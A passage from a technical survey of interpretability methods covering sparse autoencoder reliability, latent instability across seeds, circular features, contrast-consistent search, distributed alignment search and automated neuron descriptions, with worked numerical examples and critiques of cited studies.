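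Some of the small gaps are also within the noise of the tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated standard tests on a single SAE for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random seed of the test. For one-latent probing, two scores from single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is 0.03. With five latents, the threshold falls to 0.012, well below the gap of 0.05, so the more precise test favours the trained SAE.

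Two other tests were worse than noisy, because at some settings SAEs scored lower on them the longer the SAEs were trained. Both tests measure the effect of deleting the latents most associated with a concept. When Chanin compared four similar matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds, a different SAE scored best for each seed on several of the tests. A small improvement on such a test is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered more features.

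### When a matching direction never fires

The usual measure of recovery can overstate success even when the true features are known. A mixture of two features at right angles in the ratio 4 to 3 has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the stronger one. For a 2-to-1 mixture the similarity is about 0.89, just below a threshold of 0.9. A latent with the right decoder direction may also fire on the wrong inputs.

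Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this second problem in a small network like those of Elhage and colleagues. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and stored 22 of them. Bal trained a TopK SAE on the network's activations, with 128 latents, of which 4 were active at a time. All 22 stored features passed the usual test, which requires a latent with an overlap of at least 0.90. Bal then activated each feature alone 500 times. For 2 of the 22 features, the matching latent never fired, although the overlaps were above 0.999. In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active latents, the matching latent never fired for 3 of the 18 features that passed the overlap test.

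The failures came from pairs of features that the network stored in opposite directions. For example, latent 78 pointed along feature 1 and fired every time that feature was active, while feature 8 pointed almost exactly the other way. The test ignored signs, so it counted latent 78 as a match for both features. But a latent cannot take negative values, and this one never responded to feature 8. Sign matters when someone intends to use an SAE latent as a detector, though not when a search returns only a direction.

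Bal also deleted latents and forced them on, measuring the effect on the network's output. Deleting latent 78 had no effect on feature 8, because the latent was already at zero. Forcing it to a negative value raised feature 8 in the output 310 times as much as it changed the average unrelated feature, so a latent that is useless for monitoring a feature can still steer it precisely.

The audit shows that some matches were false, but the SAE may still have learned those features. The audit examined only the closest of the 128 latents for each feature, and another latent with a slightly smaller overlap may have fired correctly.

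The paper's abstract gives a much higher failure rate, up to 77 per cent, but this counts all 22 closest matches in an earlier run of the poor SAE, whether or not they passed the overlap threshold. Only one of the 17 failures in that run had passed it. Recovery also varied greatly between runs with the poor SAE's settings, from an average of 11 per cent of the stored features in early runs to 18 of 22 (82 per cent) in the later audit.

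In a trial on GPT-2 Small, 7 of 83 concepts had a latent with an overlap of at least 0.5, and one of those 7 latents never fired for its concept. The trial was too small to give a rate for real models.

### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs recovered a model's complete set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average overlap, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with an overlap of at least 0.7 each time.

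On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42 per cent. The threshold for counting latents as shared is loose enough that a pure feature in one SAE could match an even mixture of that feature and a second one in the other SAE.

Narrow SAEs agree much more often. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93 per cent agreement for SAEs with 15 latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports 92 per cent for 512 latents, 87 per cent for 4,096 and 55 per cent for 32,768, although the widest SAEs also had twice as many active latents. Paulo and Belrose found that greater width and more active latents reduced agreement, while longer training increased it.

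If two SAEs learn different latents, at least one of them must be missing true features or have latents that are not true features. This doesn't mean that either contains mixtures, because each could contain a different part of a longer list of true features. If each Llama SAE's latents were a random sample from the same list, an overlap of 30 per cent would imply a list of about 440,000 features.

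The Pythia results rule out this simple version of the idea. About 35 per cent of the latents in each of nine SAEs appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each of the other SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 per cent, would have been unique. Some latents must therefore be far more likely to recur than others. Those that don't recur could be true features from a very long list of rare ones, or mixtures that depend on the starting weights.

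Many latents without a counterpart in the other SAE have a recognisable meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic explanation predicted its activity well. But a mixture of features can also have a clear description, so this doesn't settle whether the latent is a true feature or a mixture.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent recurs. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. These unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Deleting them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers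 deleted four times as many of them as stable latents.

More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but only to about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable. Agreement between seeds therefore reflects some of what the model has learned. This makes it more informative than explanation scores, which can be high even for random networks.

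### Agreement is not accuracy

Two SAEs can also learn the same mixture instead of the true features. If the loss favours a mixture such as "dog" plus "animal", training from different seeds may produce it every time.

Training SAEs with an L1 penalty seems to make their results more repeatable but not more accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 SAEs had almost no unstable latents, although they reconstructed activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found them more consistent than TopK SAEs. But in Bal's toy network, when each SAE had about four active latents, TopK recovered every stored feature and L1 recovered only 77 per cent. TopK was also the best at recovering features in the 100-dimensional data.

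*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency and measure it by pairing the latents of two SAEs and averaging the overlap across pairs. It proposes checking this score against how well the SAEs recover the known features of artificial data. This check is essential because a method that always learned the same mixtures would get a perfect consistency score.

### Whether latents are the smallest units

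The size of an SAE affects its results more directly than the seed does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any SAE finds canonical units, meaning a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method called stitching. Adding some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's performance, so they contained information it lacked. Others behaved like latents already in the smaller SAE and could replace them.

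Some latents from the larger SAE improved the smaller one when added to it, so the smaller SAE's list was incomplete. The larger SAE's list may be incomplete too, since latents from an even larger SAE could improve it in the same way. The added latents may also not be single features, since latents for common combinations of features can improve the smaller SAE too.

To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It describes each direction as a sum of a few other directions. For example, it split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts of a larger SAE's latents often resembled the latents of a smaller SAE.

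We would expect this if the Einstein latent had absorbed more general features, just as the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S". But those three parts also describe Max Planck, so a model that can tell the two physicists apart must represent something more specific about Einstein, in this latent or elsewhere. The latent could be a mixture of that specific feature and the three general ones.

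The Einstein direction could also represent a single feature that the model has placed near related features. A meta-SAE uses only the geometry of the directions, and in an overcomplete set a single feature's direction can be a sum of others. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter could test whether later layers respond to the Einstein direction as they would to its parts together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives some evidence that certain latents are not just artifacts of one dictionary size. In its SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 73 per cent of the directions had a match in every larger dictionary.

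### Features that need several dimensions

A single direction can't capture some features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months of the year around another.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Along the direction for Monday, the reading is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading, so the reading along this direction is not enough to distinguish them. Adding a reading along a second, perpendicular direction identifies every day. Any other pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane would work equally well, so the feature is the plane with its circle.

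When the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle and equally common, variance and kurtosis are the same in every direction in the circle's plane, so a search using either measure can't identify a best direction. This is because seven evenly spaced points on a circle form a spherical 6-design, which means that the average of any power of their projections onto a direction, up to the sixth, is the same for every direction in the plane.

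Engels and colleagues count a group of related directions as a single feature only if it doesn't split into two statistically independent features or two features that never occur together. They looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and checking the result for shapes. In about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B, only those for days of the week and months of the year had a clearly interesting shape. But the researchers judged two-dimensional plots by eye, so they could have missed shapes that need more dimensions.

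They also tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activation around the circle changed the model's answer in a predictable way. GPT-2 also has the circle but does poorly at this task, so its circle may have another use or none.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, or many latents can each cover a small piece of it. The second way could give one latent for each day of the week. Each latent would have a clear meaning, but anyone who studied them separately would miss the order of the days.

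The first way can also make SAEs learn different latents. For example, a feature such as the time of day might vary continuously around a circle. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle, and so can the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the two sets would share no latents under Paulo and Belrose's test, even though both represent the same feature.

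Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly from every seed, but a latent for a feature in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing under another seed. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different seeds also occupied similar subspaces, but these were large, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the layer's, compared with 80 per cent for stable latents. The GPT-2 result is much weaker evidence for shared planes or circles than the artificial example, and some of the unstable latents could still be ordinary mixtures.

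## Searches for a named concept

Sparse autoencoders return thousands of directions, and someone has to work out what each one represents. A search for a named concept starts from the concept instead, usually with labelled examples. But nobody has labels for a model's own beliefs or preferences, so searching for these requires another way to describe the target.

### Relations in place of labels

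*Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (Kaarel Hänni, 2023) proposes writing down relations that a concept's values must satisfy, then looking for directions whose readings satisfy them. For example, a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. The hope is that a few such relations are enough to pick out the concept.

One example in the proposal is a model that predicts how a physical system changes over time. Energy and momentum stay constant as a system evolves but differ between systems, so a program could look for directions that behave in the same way. If f and g are two conserved quantities, then

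f(later) − f(now) = 0 and g(later) − g(now) = 0

Hänni asked whether a search for conserved quantities would return the familiar ones or linear combinations of them. If f and g are conserved, so is every linear combination of them, such as 2f + 3g. Conservation alone therefore can't single out the familiar quantities, and at best the search finds the subspace that the conserved quantities span. Hänni also suggested requiring the features to be uncorrelated, but this still allows mixtures. If f and g are uncorrelated and have equal variance, f + g and f − g are uncorrelated too.

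The same argument applies to any linear relation, meaning one that sets a weighted sum of a feature's readings to zero. For instance, a program could search for a model's preferences by looking for a value that averages correctly over lotteries. A ticket with a 30 per cent chance of prize A and a 70 per cent chance of prize B should be worth 0.3 times the value of A plus 0.7 times the value of B. Hänni notes that the expectation of any random variable satisfies this relation. The prize's expected weight therefore satisfies it just as its expected value to the model does, and so does any mixture of the two. Standard axioms for rational preferences don't rule out these alternatives, because ranking lotteries by the expectation of any variable satisfies the axioms too.

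Some nonlinear relations exclude mixtures. If a model plans ahead, the value it gives a situation should equal the highest value among the options available there. Suppose f and g both satisfy this relation, and f gives two options the values 3 and 1, while g gives them 0 and 4. The situation then has value 3 under f and 4 under g. The sum f + g gives the options 3 and 5 but the situation 7, so the mixture breaks the relation. The mixture would satisfy it if f and g always had their highest value at the same option.

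### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known search of this kind is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed to find what a model takes to be true. For each yes-no question, the program writes one statement that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and does the same for "no", to remove the constant difference between the two words. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that converts the reading along one direction into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two statements, the loss for one question is

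(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

This loss excludes features that both statements share, such as their topic. A probe that confidently reads the topic gives both statements the same probability, so its loss is at least 1. Mixtures of features that flip between the two statements are harder to exclude. Suppose a, b and c are independent features that each take the values +1 and −1 equally often and change sign under negation. The next table gives the average loss when the probe has no offset and a high gain, so that even a small reading produces a probability near 0 or 1.

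| Direction | Size of the reading | Average loss | Answers that match a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| a + b | 2 on half the pairs, 0 on the rest | 0.125 | Undecided on half the pairs |
| 2a + b | 3 or 1 | 0 | 100% |
| a + b + c | 3 or 1 | 0 | 75% |

The even mixture a + b is zero whenever a and b disagree. Both probabilities are then 0.5, so the loss is 0.25 on half the pairs. The mixture 2a + b is never zero, so its loss approaches zero as the gain increases, just as the loss of a does. An even mixture of three features is also never zero, so its loss approaches zero too, and its answers are the majority vote of the three.

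With a limited gain, the loss favours the single feature. If the probe's weight vector has a length of 5, the loss is about 0.00004 for a and 0.005 for 2a + b. But accuracy cannot show that 2a + b is a mixture, because it always has the same sign as a on the original inputs. New inputs where b is three times as strong would reveal the mixture, because the reading is then 2a + 3b, which has the same sign as b.

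Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten data sets. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for a classifier trained on labels. When the prompt included wrong answers to earlier questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS stayed above 82 per cent. The direction CCS finds must therefore carry information about the correct answer that the model's output does not always reflect, but a direction that mixes truth with other features could carry that information too.

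### When another feature is more prominent

CCS can also find a feature that has nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reports that property and has the lowest possible loss. This probe gives the "yes" statement a probability of 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it does not, and the reverse for the "no" statement. The theorem allows any function as a probe, but a linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a suitable direction. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether it happens in practice.

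In the first experiment, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Unsupervised searches on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly. Both statements in a pair contain the same added word, so a direction that responded only to that word would break the consistency relation. The search must have found a direction that responds to a combination of the word and the answer.

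The second experiment added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the searches predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction may only depend on whether her word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one in the answer. In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text being classified, but its examples showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her answers on company texts, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers on those texts.

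These experiments show that CCS can find the wrong feature, which is a different failure from finding a mixture. But they measured success by accuracy, so a direction like 2b + a, with a small contribution from truth, would have looked the same as b alone.

Collin Burns argued in an accompanying essay that few features behave like truth, so someone could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Each group's or person's beliefs could satisfy the same logical relations as truth, including stricter ones than negation. This objection is plausible, but the experiments tested only a few planted opinions, so they don't establish how many such features a model has.

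Another response is to remove the distracting feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately before the search. If the groups are "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between their averages. The method works only for distractions that form groups, and the search may then find the next most prominent feature, which may still not be knowledge.

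*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why prominence matters so much. On a data set about the locations of cities, CCS was 99 per cent accurate. Its accuracy was 98 per cent without the consistency term, but only 70 per cent without the confidence term. When the probe's length is limited, the confidence term rewards large readings, so it pulls the search towards directions of high variance.

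Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with an eigenvalue problem that ranks directions by how strongly the readings of the two statements oppose each other. On COPA, a data set of questions about cause and effect, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. The ranked list can therefore reveal a second feature that a single probe would miss. But the new criterion is a sum of squares (an exponent of 2), so features of equal strength tie with all their mixtures. If a and b are two such features, even a + b, which CCS would reject, scores as well as a. Nearly equal eigenvalues can indicate such ties, and Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were closer together on the data sets where CCS was unreliable.

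Newer methods search for a consistent set of answers instead of a direction, but they have a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested one such method on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model did not already associate the sun with quality. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added a cue for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) to mathematics problems, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding a difference in punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and adding one in grammatical tense lowered it by less than 2. When two features competed, most methods followed the more prominent one, regardless of which one the prompt specified.

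### Directions optimised to change an output

Other searches for a named concept test directions by intervening on them. In activation patching, a program runs the model on one input but replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. If h and h′ are the two activations, patching along a direction w gives

h + [w·(h′ − h)]w

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains w so that the patch changes the output as if the concept's value had changed. For w to score well, the value along it must differ between the two inputs and affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that w can meet both requirements by mixing two unrelated directions. One, called causally disconnected, differs in value between the inputs but does not affect the output. The other, called dormant, could affect the output but has the same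 value for both inputs.

The reason is that the effect of a patch depends on a product. If the later layers are linear, the change in the output is

[w·(h′ − h)] × [w·g]

where g is the direction that raises the output fastest. Patching along a disconnected or a dormant direction alone gives zero, because one of the factors is zero. An even mixture of the two makes both factors non-zero, and the product is then as large as any mixture of the two can make it. In this case the search prefers the mixture to both of its parts.

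Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along an even mixture of the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit gives the same output. A search for the largest change would instead select a mixture of all three units, which changes the output about twice as much.

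They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John gives something to the other person. The model should complete them with "Mary". They used DAS to search for a direction that represents which name came first. In the hidden layer of one MLP block, patching along the direction it found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Yet replacing the block's entire hidden activation did not weaken the preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this hidden layer have no effect on the block's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along the rest, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, because its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

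Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, object to calling this an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they applied the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides accept as correct. Only 20 per cent of the unit's effect remained, so the test seemed to reject a true feature.

That figure comes from leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the original test does, the third unit and the mixture of the first two units both keep their full effect. In a network with one output, only one direction affects that output, so removing the disconnected part turns every candidate into that direction. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2 the MLP block has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish some directions.

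Wu and colleagues also point out that real activations vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part. They regard the GPT-2 patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that several components share the task, so a direction that accounts for almost half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. They also consider another explanation of their result, that the block contains two signals that normally cancel and the patch alters only one. Under either explanation, the size of the patch's effect does not show that the model normally uses the direction.

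### Flexible alignment maps

DAS rotates the activation space and then swaps one or more of the new coordinates between inputs. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function meant to reveal the variables of some algorithm inside the network. Some features do not lie along straight directions, which is a reason to allow curved maps too. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations. An unlimited map can then rearrange the activations to suit the algorithm, as if they were entries in a lookup table.

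Experiments suggest that a program can often learn such a map from limited data, although the proof does not show this. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, using the same kind of task with two names. The maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly on held-out examples, even though the models could not do the task. Maps limited to rotations came close to a perfect match only in a trained model. Restricting the map therefore makes the test more informative, but it requires assuming how the network stores its features.

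*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even when a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, that agreement does not establish where the network represents each variable, and so does not locate a concept.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Pythia-1B for an absurd rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found a direction that seemed to implement it. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. Unlike a rotation alone, such a map can read a difference along one direction, amplify it, and write it along another. It linked a direction that separates men from women to one that changes the number of the verb. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant,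 because the model may use gender elsewhere, for example to choose between "he" and "she".

A similar result is harder to spot when the concept is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and it might well represent whether the last digits produce a carry. Rotations found no good match for this variable, but the slightly more flexible map did. Deleting the plane that this map found lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when random planes were deleted. This suggests the model hardly relies on the plane, although models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

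Sutter and colleagues therefore checked where ordinary activations lie in the plane. For the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, each group of inputs lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. For the carry, both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the direction that changed the sum. They could also link the same signal to changes in the sum other than 10, whereas a real carry changes it by exactly 10.

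## What automated explanations show about a direction

When a search isn't for a named concept, the directions it finds have no labels, so researchers have language models write the labels. A program runs many texts through the network and collects the passages where a direction's activation is highest. A language model then writes a short description of what these passages have in common. Finally, a language model uses the description to predict where the direction will be active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the description's score, and a direction that mixes several features can go through all of these steps and still score well.

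### From top passages to a description

Suppose a direction overlaps one feature by 0.8 and a second, at right angles to the first, by 0.6. The features fire equally often but never together, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second feature never produces a reading above 0.6, but the first does a quarter of the times it fires. If each feature fires in 10,000 passages, the 2,500 highest readings all come from the first. A language model given the top 20 passages will describe only the first feature, although the second accounts for half the passages in which the direction fires.

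Features that sometimes occur together cause a different error. A direction that mixes deception and fiction equally can score 1.41 on a story about a liar, but at most 0.71 on an honest story or a deceitful report. The top-scoring passages will mostly be stories about liars, so the explanation may be "lies told by fictional characters", which makes the mixture sound like a single concept.

According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), most methods for describing neurons give each neuron a single description. If a neuron's top passages contain two themes, the language model has to drop one or find a vaguer phrase that covers both.

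A search that used the similarity of the top examples as its criterion could even select mixtures over single features. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored directions in an image network by how alike their top five images were. Adding two neurons together usually lowered the score, but some sums scored higher than either neuron. The network may spread one feature over two neurons, which would fit superposition. Or the sum may mix two features and score higher because images that share two features look more alike than images that share one. For example, the top images for a mixture of "orange" and "striped" might all be tigers.

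The best directions in that study came from grouping similar activations and taking the centre of each group. Such a centre combines all the features the images in its group share, so a direction with a high score can still be a mixture. Group centres also scored higher than neurons in untrained networks.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Researchers ran into this problem before language models wrote the descriptions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early language model from Google. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. The neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

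Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that most activated a neuron or random direction in BERT or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons and 82 per cent of random directions, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given feature, so it mixes nearly everything the model represents. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a direction is therefore almost no evidence that the direction is a single feature.

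Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences near one another. The sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Each data set also occupies its own region of activation space and has its own extreme sentences. Across four data sets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Checking a description on several kinds of text is an easy way to expose this error.

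### What the scores measure

Heap and colleagues describe three common ways to score a description. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict the direction's reading on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real readings. In detection, the model picks out the passages in which the direction fires. In fuzzing, the model judges whether highlighted tokens make the direction fire. In another kind of test, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the test checks whether the direction's readings are higher on them than on ordinary text.

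The next table shows the results of some of these tests on the direction with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6. The description names only the stronger feature, and we assume the language model makes no mistakes. In each detection test, the direction fires in exactly half the passages.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection, with passages from the highest readings | 100% correct |
| Detection, with passages from the whole range of readings | 75% correct |
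| Simulation over all passages | Correlation of about 0.8 |
| New texts written to fit the description | Nearly all read higher than ordinary text |

The correlation in simulation roughly equals the direction's overlap with the described feature, provided that the features vary independently and by equal amounts. Detection over the whole range of activations is the most revealing test here, because the description misses every passage that contains only the weaker feature. Testing the direction on new texts written to fit the description can't reveal this omission.

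A low score may mean that the direction is a mixture of features, that the description is poor, or that the language model applied a good description badly.

### Methods that allow several descriptions

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives each neuron or latent five descriptions. The method takes 1,000 passages with activations in the top 1 per cent, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and uses a language model to describe each group. If the five descriptions are very different, the direction is classed as polysemantic.

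Sampling the top 1 per cent instead of the top 20 passages helps reveal a mixture when the features are rare. In the example with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6, the weaker feature supplies 43 per cent of the sample if each feature fires in 1 per cent of passages. But if each fires in 10 per cent, the whole sample still comes from the stronger feature.

The researchers tested five descriptions of each GPT-2 XL neuron by generating new texts, and scored each description on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the five scored 0.85 on average. The mean of all five was 0.65, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gave one description per neuron. Picking the best of five can raise the score by chance, since even the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65. The 0.85 is clearly higher, but one good description does not show that a neuron has several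 meanings. The other four descriptions averaged 0.60, against 0.49 for the borrowed ones, which is modest evidence that some neurons respond to more than one of the five themes.

The method did poorly on sparse autoencoder latents, with best-of-five scores of 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for a Gemma model. The paper's scoring formula may partly explain this, because it gives no credit when a latent has the same activation on both texts, as happens when the latent is inactive on both.

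*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) separates concepts by the size of a latent's reading. Deleting a latent's activity only within a selected range weakened the target concept about as much as deleting all of it, and did less damage to other concepts and to the model's fluency. The researchers conclude that some latents still mix related concepts. But ranges can only partly separate a mixture. In the example above, readings over 0.6 belong to the stronger feature, while lower readings can come from either.

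A third approach uses no example inputs. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tests it on models that combine an image network with a language model. The researchers gave the model a blank white image, added a latent's direction to the image network's activations, and had the language model describe the image. If the direction is a mixture of features, this adds all of them at once, including any that are missing from the examples that activate the latent most strongly. The description may still merge two features into one plausible scene.

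### Good scores on random networks

The random networks mentioned at the start show that a high average score can mean little. Heap and colleagues made them from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They used fuzzing to score descriptions of 100 latents from each sparse autoencoder. The scores for random and trained networks were closest in the larger models. A control in which every token received a new random vector each time it occurred scored near chance.

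The later version of the paper concludes that high average scores "do not, by themselves, guarantee that learned, computationally relevant features have been recovered". Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while latents from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. The researchers do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones.

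A latent that fires on a single token is easy to describe, but it can still be a mixture of features. For example, one latent for "short" had also absorbed the feature "starts with S".

Korznikov and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion using partly random autoencoders. The best of these scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Supposed reasoning features

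A more demanding test is to try to falsify the description. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that respond more strongly to step-by-step reasoning than to ordinary web text. Other researchers had used this contrast to identify "reasoning features". But words such as "wait" and "let" are more common in reasoning texts, so a latent that detects those words would show the same contrast.

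Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the largest contrast in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents responded, including those with weak effects. In the main comparisons, 23 to 66 per cent showed a large effect.

The researchers then selected 248 latents that had not responded and had a language model look for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate the latent, and it paraphrased reasoning texts to try to keep their meaning without activating the latent. None of the 248 met the definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so even a good feature might have failed. The result would be more convincing if latents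 with a known meaning had passed the same procedure.

Ma and colleagues explain the findings with a simple model in which a reasoning text contains a fixed cue plus variation spread over many other directions. The L1 penalty reduces each latent value by λ/2 and sets values smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the variation has a total size of 1 spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue's value drops to 0.8, while most of the other values, typically about 0.1, are below the cutoff of 0.2 and become zero. Their theorem shows that, on average, no more than about 5 per cent of the variation's squared size remains.

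In this model, the autoencoder returns a single feature with the wrong label. The experimental results are also consistent with a mixture, because a direction that combines "wait" with some aspect of reasoning would respond to the inserted word too. Ma and colleagues say they have not ruled out such mixtures.

### Controlling false discoveries

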